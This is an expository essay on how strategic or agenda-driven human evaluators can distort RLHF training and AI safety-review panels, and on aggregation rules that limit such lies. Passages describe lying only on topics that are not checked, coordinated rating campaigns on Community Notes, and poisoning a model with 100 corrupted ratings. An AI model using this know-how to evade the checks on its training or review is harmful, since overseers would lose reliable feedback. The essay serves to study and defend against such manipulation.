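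The proof of honesty also covers only evaluators who want to maximize their own weight, but many agenda-driven evaluators want weight so that they can use it later. With 100 evaluators and 1,000 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets a at about 0.064, so a completely false report in a round with one comparison reduces an evaluator's weight by at most 6.4%. An evaluator could report accurately for years, then lie about the one comparison they care about and keep most of their weight.

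### Good behavior on checks, lies when it matters

Reliability scores summarize a person's whole record, so someone who lies only on selected topics can still score well. For example, an evaluator might be right 90% of the time when trying to be accurate but deliberately give the wrong verdict on one topic that makes up 5% of the work. Their overall accuracy would be about 86%. If a typical honest evaluator is right 80% of the time, a reliability score would give the liar more influence than the honest evaluator, even on the topic of the lies.

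The developer could keep a separate score for each topic, but a narrow topic may have too few ratings to estimate one. Hidden gold questions on sensitive topics would help more. If one in 20 comparisons on a topic is a hidden gold question, someone who lies on 20 comparisons has a 64% chance of getting at least one gold question wrong. The developer would then have to rule out an honest mistake.

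Checking real work afterward is harder to evade. In the method that Steinhardt and colleagues propose, the overseer checks random items only after the evaluators have finished, so evaluators can't know in advance which items will be checked. However, the guarantee applies to the average quality of the answers the method selects. With ε at 0.05, as many as 500 of 10,000 selected answers could be worthless if the rest were perfect. Hillel and colleagues needed only 100 corrupted ratings among 10,000 to teach a model false financial news, so a group with an agenda could succeed without exceeding that limit. To protect a sensitive topic, the overseer would have to check a separate sample from that topic.

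### Community Notes

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, is the largest public test of scoring by patterns of agreement. Contributors write short notes on posts that may be misleading, and other contributors rate the notes. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google now have similar systems. Eight AI bots write half of the notes on X, according to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, so many raters are also judging the work of AI.

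Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the formula at the center of the system. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the software models it as

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(rater) is how generous a particular rater is. The two f values place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political left and right. The remaining term, i(note), is the note's helpfulness score. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings, and a note normally needs a score above 0.40 to appear.

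In a simple example, μ is 0.17, all raters are equally generous, and each rater is at −0.5 or +0.5 on the scale. If both sides rate a note as helpful, its score is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. If everyone at +0.5 calls it helpful and everyone at −0.5 calls it unhelpful, the viewpoint term accounts for the difference and the score is only 0.33. The score is still 0.33 if 90 raters are at +0.5 and ten are at −0.5, so 90% support is not enough. The real software also penalizes large values, and it penalizes helpfulness scores five times as heavily as viewpoints, so one-sided support counts for even less.

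This aim differs from finding the most reliable raters. A partisan who gives their opinion honestly still contributes useful information, because the software adjusts for their viewpoint. A large group that votes the same way on everything gains little from its size.

### Notes that never appear

Requiring agreement across viewpoints keeps most notes from appearing. In the January 2025 data that Selvam and colleagues analyzed, 60% of ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had reached that status. Another 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* explains that notes stay in this category when raters who disagree on an issue can't reach a consensus. This happens most with notes on divisive subjects, where raters are also most likely to have an agenda.

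Even successful notes may come too late. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average delay of 26 hours, by which time most people who will see a post have already seen it. The share of notes that X published also fell, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

In October 2026, the company NewsGuard reported that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of the false claims about the US midterm elections in its study (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). Only 13 posts had a correction. The 93.1% figure doesn't separate posts on which nobody wrote a good note from posts on which raters failed to agree.

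A developer could apply the same rule to model training by keeping only the comparisons on which evaluators with different viewpoints agree. Evaluators with an agenda on one side would find it harder to push the model their way, but the model would learn little from human feedback about contested questions. On a release panel, the rule would favor caution, because a system would stay unreleased until both sides approved it.

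### Bias and coordination among raters

Truong and colleagues tested X's published code on simulated ratings, so they knew how helpful each note really was. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the software missed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. In more realistic simulations, where each person rated a small share of 20,000 notes, it missed roughly 40% or more, even though every rater was honest. If raters differed greatly in generosity, it missed more than 80%. When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80% of those it published fell short of the standard for helpfulness.

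Many of these errors were small. In a simulation without polarization, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have appeared. But honest people's biases can seriously damage a system that learns only from their ratings, particularly when the ratings are sparse.

The researchers then added raters who behaved honestly on poor notes but marked down any note good enough to publish. X's software removes raters who agree with its verdicts less than two thirds of the time. This filter worked while the dishonest raters were few, but at about 12% of all raters they began to change the verdicts. The filter then no longer removed them, and no helpful notes were published. Raters who targeted only one side's notes needed to be about 20% of the total to suppress those notes, or as few as 5% if the honest raters were polarized and chose notes according to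 viewpoint. The other side's notes were almost unaffected.

Twelve percent of the 1.15 million raters in X's data would be nearly 140,000 people. But contributors choose which notes to rate, so a much smaller group can make up a large share of a particular note's raters. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be the first documented political case, in which a group of users worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from Conservative accounts' posts. An unusually large number of notes disappeared from 84 posts by then Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others. Indicator could not establish who was behind the operation.

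Coordinated raters may also be able to get poor notes published. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, tested the core formula on past ratings. Among notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, up to 10.7% could have passed the threshold for publication with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. The figure was at most 1% for the lowest-scoring quarter and zero for notes that raters had clearly rejected. Close decisions are much easier to manipulate than clear ones, as they were for the panel of ten.

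These results don't account for X's other safeguards or for honest users, who often rate a note after it appears and can cause it to disappear again. X looks for accounts that vote together suspiciously often, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. Repeated manipulation is harder than a single attempt because the same accounts leave a longer record.

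After this research, X added a check that uses the ratings it requests from some contributors on particular notes. It calculates a second score for each note from those ratings alone and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X sampled 1% of contributors for each note, a coordinated group would need a hundred times as many accounts. The check resembles the random assignment in Steinhardt and colleagues' method, since people with an agenda can no longer count on rating the notes they care about. But X has no overseer who judges a sample of the notes, so the second score can't expose a bias that most contributors share.

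## Rules under which misreporting does not pay

Trimming, reliability scores and spot checks limit the damage a lie can do. A developer can also look for an aggregation rule that gives evaluators nothing to gain by lying, so it no longer matters which of them are sincere. Such rules exist, but some serve the evaluators badly as a group, and the better ones work only for certain kinds of decision.

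### What strategyproofness requires

A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. For each evaluator, this means

utility(honest report, others' reports) ≥ utility(any other report, others' reports)

for all the preferences the evaluator might have and all the reports the others might make. This is stricter than an equilibrium. Honest reporting by all ten reviewers is an equilibrium when the panel takes an average, but the rule isn't strategyproof, because if two supporters of release exaggerate and fall just short of the bar, a third can gain by joining them.

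Under a strategyproof rule, evaluators don't have to guess what the others will do, and the developer doesn't have to guess how many evaluators are strategic. Some cities use such rules to assign pupils to schools.

A weaker version of strategyproofness, called ε-strategyproofness, requires that no lie can raise an evaluator's utility by more than ε. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply both definitions to RLHF, comparing expected utilities because choices in the Bradley-Terry model are partly random.

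### Three or more options

Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, because a vote against the option you prefer can only help the other one. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, covers rules that pick a winner from voters' rankings without using chance. If voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only such rule that is strategyproof is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favorite always wins.

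The theorem limits what a developer can achieve by replacing the Borda count. An and Du suggest rules that choose an option whenever a majority prefers it to each rival, which they consider less manipulable. But an evaluator can still gain by misreporting under such a rule. Suppose three evaluators rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so no answer beats both rivals. If the developer keeps A in such cases, the second evaluator gets the answer she likes least. If she reports C-B-A instead, C beats both rivals and is chosen, which she prefers to A.

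Gibbard extended the result in 1977 to rules that use chance. A strategyproof rule of this kind must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on a single voter's ranking or chooses between two fixed options. If the rule must also choose any option that everyone ranks first, only a random dictatorship remains. The developer draws one voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and adopts that voter's reported favorite. A voter gains nothing by lying, because the report matters only if that voter is drawn, and the option it ranks first is then adopted. On the panel of ten, a random dictatorship would release the system 40% of the time, although six of the ten reviewers oppose release.

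### One ideal point

Both theorems assume that voters may have any preferences. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin showed that medians are strategyproof if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one ideal point on a line and likes results less the further they lie from it on either side.

Suppose evaluators each report how long a model's answers should be, and the developer uses the median, which is 300 words. Someone whose ideal is 200 words is already below the median, so asking for 50 words doesn't change it, and asking for more than 300 can only move it further from 200. If the developer used the mean instead, the same person could shorten the answers by exaggerating.

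Moulin also allowed the designer to add fixed votes before the count. If the panel added five scores of 0 to its ten real scores, the median of all 15 would be the third-lowest real score. The panel would then release a system only if at least eight reviewers gave it 6 or more. This rule is more cautious than an ordinary median but still strategyproof.

Single-peaked preferences are plausible for length or for a safety score, but not everyone has them. A user who wants either a one-line answer or a complete one, and finds anything in between useless, has two peaks. If the median is an unhelpful 300 words, this user may gain by asking for whichever extreme is easier to reach.

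### How one evaluator can ruin a trained model

A trained model has many features, so a single line is rarely enough. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe each answer by d numbers, such as its accuracy and length. An evaluator's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of these numbers:

reward = weight₁ × feature₁ + … + weight_d × feature_d

Each of k evaluators judges n comparisons and cares about the average reward they would get from the trained model's answers. The developer wants the policy, or way of choosing answers, with the highest welfare, the average of all the evaluators' rewards. One existing method estimates each evaluator's weights and looks for the policy that does best on average.

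Kleine Buening and colleagues show how one evaluator can defeat this method by exaggerating on a feature that nobody cares about. The table gives a version of their example with ten evaluators and illustrative feature names.

| | Accuracy | Mentions of a product | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| True weights of each of nine evaluators | 1/9 | 0 | 0 |
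| True weights of the tenth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights the tenth reports | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If all ten evaluators report honestly, A's total reward is 0.990 and B's is 0.1, so the developer chooses A. If the tenth evaluator pretends to care only about bullet points, B's apparent total rises to 0.995 and the developer chooses B. The evaluators' actual total is then 0.1, about a tenth of what A would have given them. If the tenth evaluator's gain were smaller, the share of the reward lost would be even closer to 100%.

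This lie works because the nine sincere evaluators have small weights and the liar claims the largest weight allowed. The developer could stop it by rescaling everyone's weights to the same length, but other lies would still work. In another example from the paper, one evaluator values only the first of two features and a second values only the other. Answer A has features (0.5, 0.5) and answer B has (0.75, 0). If both report honestly, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first evaluator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which she prefers. With rescaled weights, B would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

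A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method for making the worst-off evaluator as well off as possible. An evaluator can appear to be the worst off by pretending that answer A would make her miserable.

### The cost of ruling out every lie

A strategyproof method would remove all these opportunities, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method does k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of evaluators. With ten evaluators, it may achieve only a tenth of the possible welfare, and collecting more data doesn't help.

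They prove this by treating training as an election. If every answer has a feature of its own, an evaluator's weights can express any ranking of the answers, so a strategyproof training method would be a strategyproof voting rule. Gibbard showed that the only such rules are dictatorships, choices between two fixed options, and lotteries over these two kinds of rule.

The remaining step is to find preferences for which all of these rules do badly. Suppose each of ten evaluators has a different favorite answer, worth 1 to them, and all share the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Every other answer is worth almost nothing. Picking the shared second choice would give average welfare of 0.99. A dictator, whether or not chosen at random, always picks one person's favorite, which gives an average of about 0.1. A rule limited to two fixed answers does no better, because the shared second choice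 may be any of hundreds of answers, and a fixed pair will usually miss it.

The result shows that no strategyproof method can guarantee a good compromise for all possible preferences, but the loss can be smaller for some preferences. For example, if all ten evaluators had the same favorite, a random dictator would choose it every time and lose nothing.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict their method to problems where the available policies fill a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension for each feature. The developer can then set the average level of any feature anywhere between its minimum and maximum, regardless of the other features.

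Their method is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an evaluator's recorded choices most probable. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Calculate a separate MLE for each evaluator from that person's n comparisons.
2. Build a confidence set around each MLE, containing the weights that are also consistent with the person's choices. The set shrinks as n grows, and it is narrowest in directions where the compared answers differed most.
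3. Pick one set of weights from each evaluator's confidence set and take the median for each feature separately. Do this for every possible combination of picks and keep all the resulting medians.
4. For each policy, calculate the expected reward under every one of these medians and keep the lowest value.
5. Return the policy whose lowest value is highest.

Suppose three evaluators have estimated weights on brevity of −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and the policy can set brevity anywhere from −1 to 1. If each estimate could be off by 0.1, the median weight lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The algorithm sets brevity to 1, because this is worth at least 0.2. If each estimate could be off by 0.4, the median lies between −0.1 and 0.7. Setting brevity to 1 might now do harm, so the algorithm leaves it at 0.

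With unlimited data, the confidence sets shrink to points and the method is exactly strategyproof. The best policy sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative, which amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature. Someone who wants brevity and is outvoted can't change the result by claiming to want it ten times as much, and someone in the majority already has what they want.

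The lie about bullet points would also have had no effect under the median. Nine of the ten evaluators give bullet points no weight, so the median weight is zero whatever the tenth reports.

### How much a lie can still gain

With limited data, an error in the estimates can push a median to the wrong side of zero, and an evaluator may gain by misreporting to guard against this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

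gain from lying ≤ C × κ × √[(d + ln(k/δ)) / n]

Here C is a constant, and κ is larger when the evaluator's comparisons give less information about the policies that might result. An evaluator can't change κ by lying, because κ depends on which answers the developer shows them, not on their verdicts.

Since n is under a square root, four times the data halves the limit. With 15 features, ten evaluators and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.14 for 1,000 comparisons per evaluator, 0.07 for 4,000 and 0.036 for 16,000. Hiring more evaluators does not reduce the gain, because n is the number of comparisons per evaluator. The constant can also be large, since it includes a factor of about 5 if rewards can be as large as 1, and about 150 if they can be as large as 5.

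The other bound limits how far the resulting policy's welfare falls short of the best possible:

shortfall ≤ C × √[d ln(k/δ) / k] + C × k × κ* × √[(d + ln(k/δ)) / n]

Here κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy, using the evaluator with the worst coverage. The term with k in the denominator is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as the number of evaluators grows. The other term is the loss from having to estimate everyone's weights, and it grows with the number of evaluators. To halve both, a developer would need about four times as many evaluators, each making 64 times as many comparisons, or 256 times as much data in total.

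Evaluators can still exaggerate under this method, since overstating a weight in its true direction never hurts them. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same bound on welfare holds even if they do. Exaggeration may even help the developer by making it clearer whether a weight is positive or negative.

The bound on welfare may not hold, because the proof assumes that the median and the average converge as the number of evaluators grows. They converge if opinions are spread symmetrically. But suppose 60% of evaluators slightly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% need it badly, with a weight of 1. The average is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, however many people the developer asks. The method would remove the feature, although keeping it would give higher welfare.

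### Features that depend on one another

The hyperrectangle assumption lets evaluators vote on each feature separately. It is reasonable for features such as tone and formatting, which a model can usually change independently, but less so for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Aggregation* notes that a very helpful answer may necessarily carry some risk of harm.

If a model must trade one feature off against another, taking medians of the reported weights no longer removes the incentive to lie. Suppose the model must choose between a helpful answer with features (1, 0) and a cautious one with features (0, 1), and the developer knows everyone's reported weights exactly.

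| | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on caution |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluator | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Second evaluator | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Third evaluator | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Median if all are honest | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Median if the first reports no weight on caution | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If all three evaluators report honestly, the developer chooses the cautious answer, which two of them prefer. The first evaluator can get the helpful answer by hiding that she also values caution. Under the hyperrectangle assumption, the developer could maximize both features, so the first evaluator would have no reason to lie.

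The method also needs the right list of features. If evaluators care about something the list leaves out, the proofs apply only to an approximation of their preferences. Adding features to make the list more complete raises d, which weakens both bounds, and makes conflicts between features more likely.

### Pooled votes and pairs of answers

Most developers pool their evaluators' votes instead of estimating separate weights for each person. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find that pooled RLHF can be strategyproof. They assume, as Kleine Buening and colleagues do, that rewards are linear. They also assume that the trained model faces the same mix of paired choices as the evaluators did, and picks between the two answers with the probabilities its reward function implies.

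On average, such a model serves each person exactly as well as drawing an evaluator at random for each pair of answers and copying their choice. If evaluators always vote for the answer they prefer, nobody can gain by lying, because a false vote only makes the model more likely to choose the answer the liar likes less.

In the Borda example, by contrast, two supporters of B helped it win by lying about A and C because the developer used the votes to pick one winner from three answers. If the model had to choose between A and C, the same lie would make it choose C more often, which neither supporter of B wants. Whether lying helps an evaluator therefore depends on how the developer uses the rewards as well as how it collects the votes. Training that pushes a model strongly toward its highest-scoring answers is closer to the Borda example.

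The result also changes if honest choices are noisy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest evaluator whose reward is 1 higher for one answer than for the other would choose it 73% of the time. Choosing it every time more than doubles the evaluator's influence on that comparison. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that more exaggeration always brings a further gain in this setting. Such exaggeration is a mild form of lying, since the evaluator still votes for the answer they prefer, but it gives decisive people more influence than hesitant ones.

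Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a single model can reproduce the average effects of a random dictatorship, or come as close to them as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need to train a separate model for each person. But a random dictatorship can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. This happens when a few people feel strongly about something and nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite.

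The worst case did not arise in four sets of real preferences, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, language-model answers and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. In each, a random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, and the loss was smaller where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people disagreed mostly about how much things mattered, not about which option was better, so one person's choice was often acceptable to the others.

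### When only some evaluators are strategic

In the bullet-point example, one strategic evaluator does great harm even though the other nine are sincere, so a developer can't dismiss the problem by saying that most people are honest. But the liar has to know which features the others ignore and be able to claim a much larger weight than they have, so the example doesn't prove that one liar will usually do great harm.

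The impossibility result still holds when most evaluators are sincere, as long as the developer doesn't know which ones are. Any evaluator could be the strategic one, and the others could sincerely report any preferences. To rule out every profitable lie, the rule must make honesty the best choice for each evaluator whatever the others report, which is the definition of strategyproofness. The developer would therefore face the same worst-case loss with one strategic evaluator as with ten.

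A developer who will tolerate some lies has more options. A method that does well with honest reports may serve people better than a random dictatorship that nobody can manipulate, provided lies are rare or small. The choice depends partly on how much the evaluators disagree. When they nearly agree, a strategyproof rule makes the outcome only slightly worse, but few of them have much reason to lie. The rule is likely to worsen the outcome most when they disagree sharply, which is also when lying is most tempting.

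Strategyproofness also covers only evaluators who care about the result and act alone. Adversarial evaluators may lie even under a median rule. A reward-seeking evaluator who doesn't care how the model behaves has no reason to lie under such a rule, but also has no reason to read the answers, so the developer must rely on payments or checks.

Evaluators who work together can gain even when neither could gain alone. Suppose a model can set each of two features to −1 or 1, and three evaluators have these weights:

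| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | 3 |
| Cara | −1 | −1 |

If all three are honest, both medians are negative and the developer sets both features to −1. Ana and Ben each get a reward of −2, and Cara gets 2. But if Ana claims to like the second feature and Ben claims to like the first, both medians become positive. Ana and Ben now get 2 each, while Cara gets −2. The deal raises the total from −2 to 2, so it isn't clearly bad for the group, but the developer no longer knows what anyone wants. Someone with two accounts could do something worse by outvoting Cara on every feature without making a deal.

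### Honest preferences and false assessments

Even a perfectly strategyproof rule ensures only that reviewers on a safety panel report their preferences truthfully, but the developer wants to know what they think of the system. Suppose a reviewer thinks a system deserves a 4, but its maker has promised her a bonus that grows with the panel's final score, so her ideal result is now 10. If the panel uses a median, she can do no better than report 10. This is an honest report under Moulin's theorem because 10 is the result she wants, but it misleads the developer about her assessment. Three sponsored reviewers were enough to raise the panel's median from 5 to 7.

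The same problem arises in RLHF. In the model that Kleine Buening and colleagues use, an evaluator's reward function includes every reason they have to favor one policy over another. If a company pays an evaluator according to how often the trained model recommends its product, the evaluator's true weights favor the product. The Pessimistic Median of MLEs stops the evaluator from gaining much by exaggerating those weights, but it still counts the true weights as it would any other evaluator's.

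A defender of strategyproof rules could reply that they were never meant to measure facts. A developer who asks how a model should behave needs to know people's preferences, and may not need to know their reasons. This defense may not cover sponsored evaluators. Coyne argues that annotators can have authority over a model's behavior only if they are a random or representative selection of the public, and Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that their evaluators represent the people whom the model should serve. A company that places paid supporters among the evaluators breaks this assumption even if every supporter reports their preferences truthfully.

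A strategyproof rule also can't give evaluators preferences they don't have. An evaluator with no view on two answers can't gain by lying about them, but their vote is still counted. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether annotations measure real preferences before deciding how to combine them.

If a reviewer wants the panel's score to match what she believes, her preferred score is her honest assessment, and a median gives her no reason to report anything else. A developer can make this more likely by excluding people with a financial interest in the result. It can also keep individual scores secret, so that a sponsor who pays for a score of 10 can't check whether the reviewer gave it. But secrecy doesn't help if the sponsor pays for a high final score, because the reviewer then has her own reason to report 10.

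## What the presence of honest participants changes

Under rules that aren't strategyproof, sincere people often lose to strategic ones, as the panel's six opponents of release did when three supporters exaggerated. But honesty can also help a designer, who can write the rules so that one honest person's report is enough to undo a lie told by everyone else.

### Sincere and strategic families in Boston

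From 1999 to 2005, Boston assigned more than 75,000 pupils to public schools by a rule that gave priority to first choices. In the first round, each school considered only the pupils who had listed it first and admitted them in order of priority, based on factors such as distance and siblings. Schools with seats left then considered the pupils who had listed them second, and so on. Every admission was final, so a family that used its first choice on a school it couldn't get might find its second choice already full.

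*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) analyzes this rule when some families list schools in their true order and others list strategically. Suppose Uma, Sam and Tina all prefer school A to B and B to C, and each school has one seat. Uma has the highest priority at A, and Sam has higher priority than Tina at B. Uma and Sam list the schools truthfully, but Tina sees that she can't get into A and lists B first. In the first round, A admits Uma and B admits Tina. Sam then applies to B, finds it full and ends up at C.

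In 2005 Boston switched to deferred acceptance, under which every admission is provisional until the end. A rejected pupil applies to the next school on their list, and that school keeps the applicants with the highest priority. Here all three pupils apply to A, which keeps Uma. Sam and Tina then apply to B, which keeps Sam. Listing B first wouldn't help Tina, because B would hold her place only until Sam applied.

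| | Boston rule, with Tina listing B first | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Uma | A | A |
| Sam (sincere) | C | B |
| Tina (strategic) | B | C |

Tina gains under the Boston rule only because Sam is sincere. If he also listed B first, his priority would get him the seat.

Pathak and Sönmez prove the general result that sincere pupils lose priority to strategic ones in equilibrium. To find the equilibrium outcomes, they rewrite each school's priority list. The top group contains all the strategic pupils and the sincere pupils who rank the school first. Sincere pupils who rank it second come next, then those who rank it third, and each group keeps the original order. The equilibrium outcomes are exactly the stable assignments under the rewritten lists. An assignment is stable if nobody prefers being unassigned, and nobody prefers a school that has a free seat or has admitted someone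 with lower priority. Sam drops below Tina at school B, so he goes to C in the only stable assignment.

Strategic pupils therefore do at least as well in the best equilibrium of the Boston rule as under deferred acceptance. They could do worse in another equilibrium, but in simulations with Boston's data the choice of equilibrium affected fewer than one pupil on average. In the best equilibrium, a sincere pupil who learns to strategize is never worse off. The other strategic pupils never benefit from this, so informed families have little reason to teach others to strategize.

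Some sincere pupils benefit from the Boston rule at the expense of other sincere pupils. A sincere pupil whose favorite is school B moves ahead of every sincere pupil who ranks B second.

*Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) found evidence of both sophisticated and unsophisticated families in the city's records. Nearly 20% of pupils listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and 27% of those pupils got no school on their list. A parents' group with about 180 members advised families to put a less popular school first, or to follow a popular first choice with a safe second one. The group's leader opposed the switch to deferred acceptance.

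*Fair Procedures with Naive Agents* (König, Kübler and colleagues, 2019) tested in a laboratory whether people support the rule that favors them. Eight participants competed for school seats worth between €4 and €12, and the experimenters forced those ranked second and third to list the schools truthfully. Under the Boston rule, these two should earn €6 and €4 less than if seats were assigned by rank, while five lower-ranked participants should each earn €2 more. Participants tended to vote for the Boston rule if they could strategize and against it if they couldn't.

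In a second experiment, a majority of voters still chose the Boston rule even though they had nothing at stake. The main reason they gave was that people who play the game well deserve to earn more. Some evaluators may likewise see strategic reporting as skill rather than dishonesty, which would make appeals to their honesty less effective.

### Groups that gain by being sincere

The Boston theorem assumes that each school ranks all its applicants in a strict order. In practice, many pupils have equal priority and a lottery decides between them. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2018) shows that some groups then gain by being sincere, as long as others know they are sincere.

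Suppose Ivy and Leo each value a place at school A at 10, a place at school B at 9 and anything else at 0. School A has one seat. School B has two, and two other pupils are certain to list it first. If Leo knows that Ivy is sincere, he expects her to list A first. He would have a one-half chance of a seat if he also listed A first, worth 5 on average, and a two-thirds chance if he listed B first, worth 6. He therefore lists B first, and Ivy gets A. If Ivy were strategic, there would be another equilibrium in which Leo listed A first and she listed B first.

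Ivy's sincerity works as a commitment, which Babaioff and colleagues compare to a firm moving first and leaving its rivals to adapt. They prove that even in large random markets, a constant share of pupils can expect to do strictly better by being sincere, and another constant share by being strategic. Sincerity hurts a pupil most when their second choice is also popular, because if they lose the lottery for their first choice, they may miss out on their second too.

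The advantage depends on reputation, and families can rarely observe whether a particular child is sincere. They may guess from the child's neighborhood or school, so the advantage goes to a group with a reputation for sincerity. A member of that group who secretly strategized would still do at least as well as if they had been sincere.

This may help explain why field studies disagree. Babaioff and colleagues report that sincere and strategic families both gained from the Boston rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, though strategic families gained more, and that results from Barcelona were similar. A study of one Beijing neighborhood found that sincere families gained relative to strategic ones. In Amsterdam, pupils did better under deferred acceptance.

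*Multi-District School Choice*, by Gonczarowski, Yin and Zhang, shows that other people's sincerity can also hurt strategic people when families can choose between districts. In the paper's example, a sincere girl would waste her first choice in the district she prefers and get no place there, so she enrolls in the neighboring district and takes the seat a strategic pupil wanted. If she learned to strategize, she could get a place in her preferred district, and he would get the seat he wanted. The Boston theorem's conclusion about who loses therefore applies to a closed system and can change when participants can leave.

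### Honest customers and a monopoly

Strategic people can benefit from honest ones even when they don't compete for the same seats. Severinov and Deneckere (2006), in *Screening when some agents are nonstrategic*, study a monopoly where some customers have only a limited ability to misrepresent how much they want its product. They find that customers who are better at misrepresenting themselves benefit from the presence of those who are worse at it.

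Suppose half of a firm's customers value its product at $10 and half at $4, and the product costs nothing to make. If all the customers are strategic, the firm does best by charging $10. It earns an average of $5 per customer, compared with $4 if it charges $4 and sells to everyone.

Now suppose that half of each group always states its true valuation. The firm can ask customers what the product is worth to them and charge each one the amount they state. Honest customers pay $7 on average, and strategic ones all claim $4, so the firm earns an average of $5.50. A strategic customer who values the product at $10 now keeps $6, where before they kept nothing, because the honest customers make it worthwhile for the firm to offer a low price.

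In this example, the firm changes its policy only if more than a third of its customers are honest. In Severinov and Deneckere's model, where the firm also chooses how much to sell to each customer, any positive share is enough. The firm then sells something to everyone who values the product at more than it costs to produce, including customers a monopoly might otherwise have turned away. But the example shows that honest customers may gain nothing from this.

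### What purely strategic groups cannot reveal

Designers can also use honesty deliberately. Suppose five reviewers all know whether a system is safe, and the developer, who doesn't, wants to release it only if it is. Three reviewers want release whether or not the system is safe, and the other two oppose it either way. If all five care only about the outcome, no mechanism can guarantee the right decision. Nobody's preferences depend on safety, so any set of reports that is an equilibrium when the system is safe is also an equilibrium when it is dangerous.

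The economist Eric Maskin turned this observation into a general condition, now called Maskin monotonicity. A state is a full description of the facts that matter, and a social choice rule lists the right outcomes for each state. The condition applies whenever outcome a is right in state R but not in state R′. There must then be some person and some other outcome b such that

in R, the person likes a at least as much as b

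in R′, the person strictly prefers b to a

Without such a person, nobody has a new reason to change their report when the state changes from R to R′, so the equilibrium that produced a remains an equilibrium. Maskin proved that a rule must meet this condition for every equilibrium to give a right outcome. The developer's rule fails it because no reviewer's preferences change.

Dutta and Sen prove that a single partially honest person removes the need for Maskin monotonicity. With at least three participants, the designer can implement every rule that satisfies a much weaker condition called no veto power. This condition requires the rule to count an outcome as right whenever all participants, or all but one, consider it the best possible. The designer has to know that a partially honest person is present, but not who it is.

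The developer's rule satisfies the no-veto-power condition because neither release nor refusal is the favorite of four of the five reviewers. If four wanted release, the condition would require releasing even a dangerous system, and the theorem would no longer apply. Including payments in the possible outcomes can solve this problem. If everyone wants more money for themselves, they will rarely agree on the best outcome, so the condition holds automatically.

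### How one honest person breaks a shared lie

In Dutta and Sen's mechanism, each participant reports a state, an outcome and a positive whole number. The designer then applies two rules:

1. If all participants, or all but one, report the same state and the same outcome, and that outcome is right for that state, the designer chooses it.
2. Otherwise, whoever reported the highest number gets the outcome they named.

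If the five reviewers all truthfully report "dangerous, do not release", no reviewer can change the result alone, because the other four still agree. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium.

If all five falsely report "safe, release", nobody can change the result alone either, so with purely strategic reviewers this lie would also be an equilibrium. But a partially honest reviewer can tell the truth without affecting the outcome, and she prefers to do so. Once she reports "dangerous", one more dissenter is enough to trigger the second rule. At least one of the remaining four opposes release, and he can block it by dissenting and naming a high number.

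The result of such a contest isn't stable either, unless at least four reviewers already have their favorite outcome, because anyone else could name a higher number. The no-veto-power condition ensures that if four reviewers are satisfied, the outcome is a right one. Dutta and Sen define each state by the participants' preferences, but the same argument works when the state includes a fact such as whether a system is safe.

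The mechanism works only because the honest person's report doesn't affect the outcome, so the truth costs her nothing.

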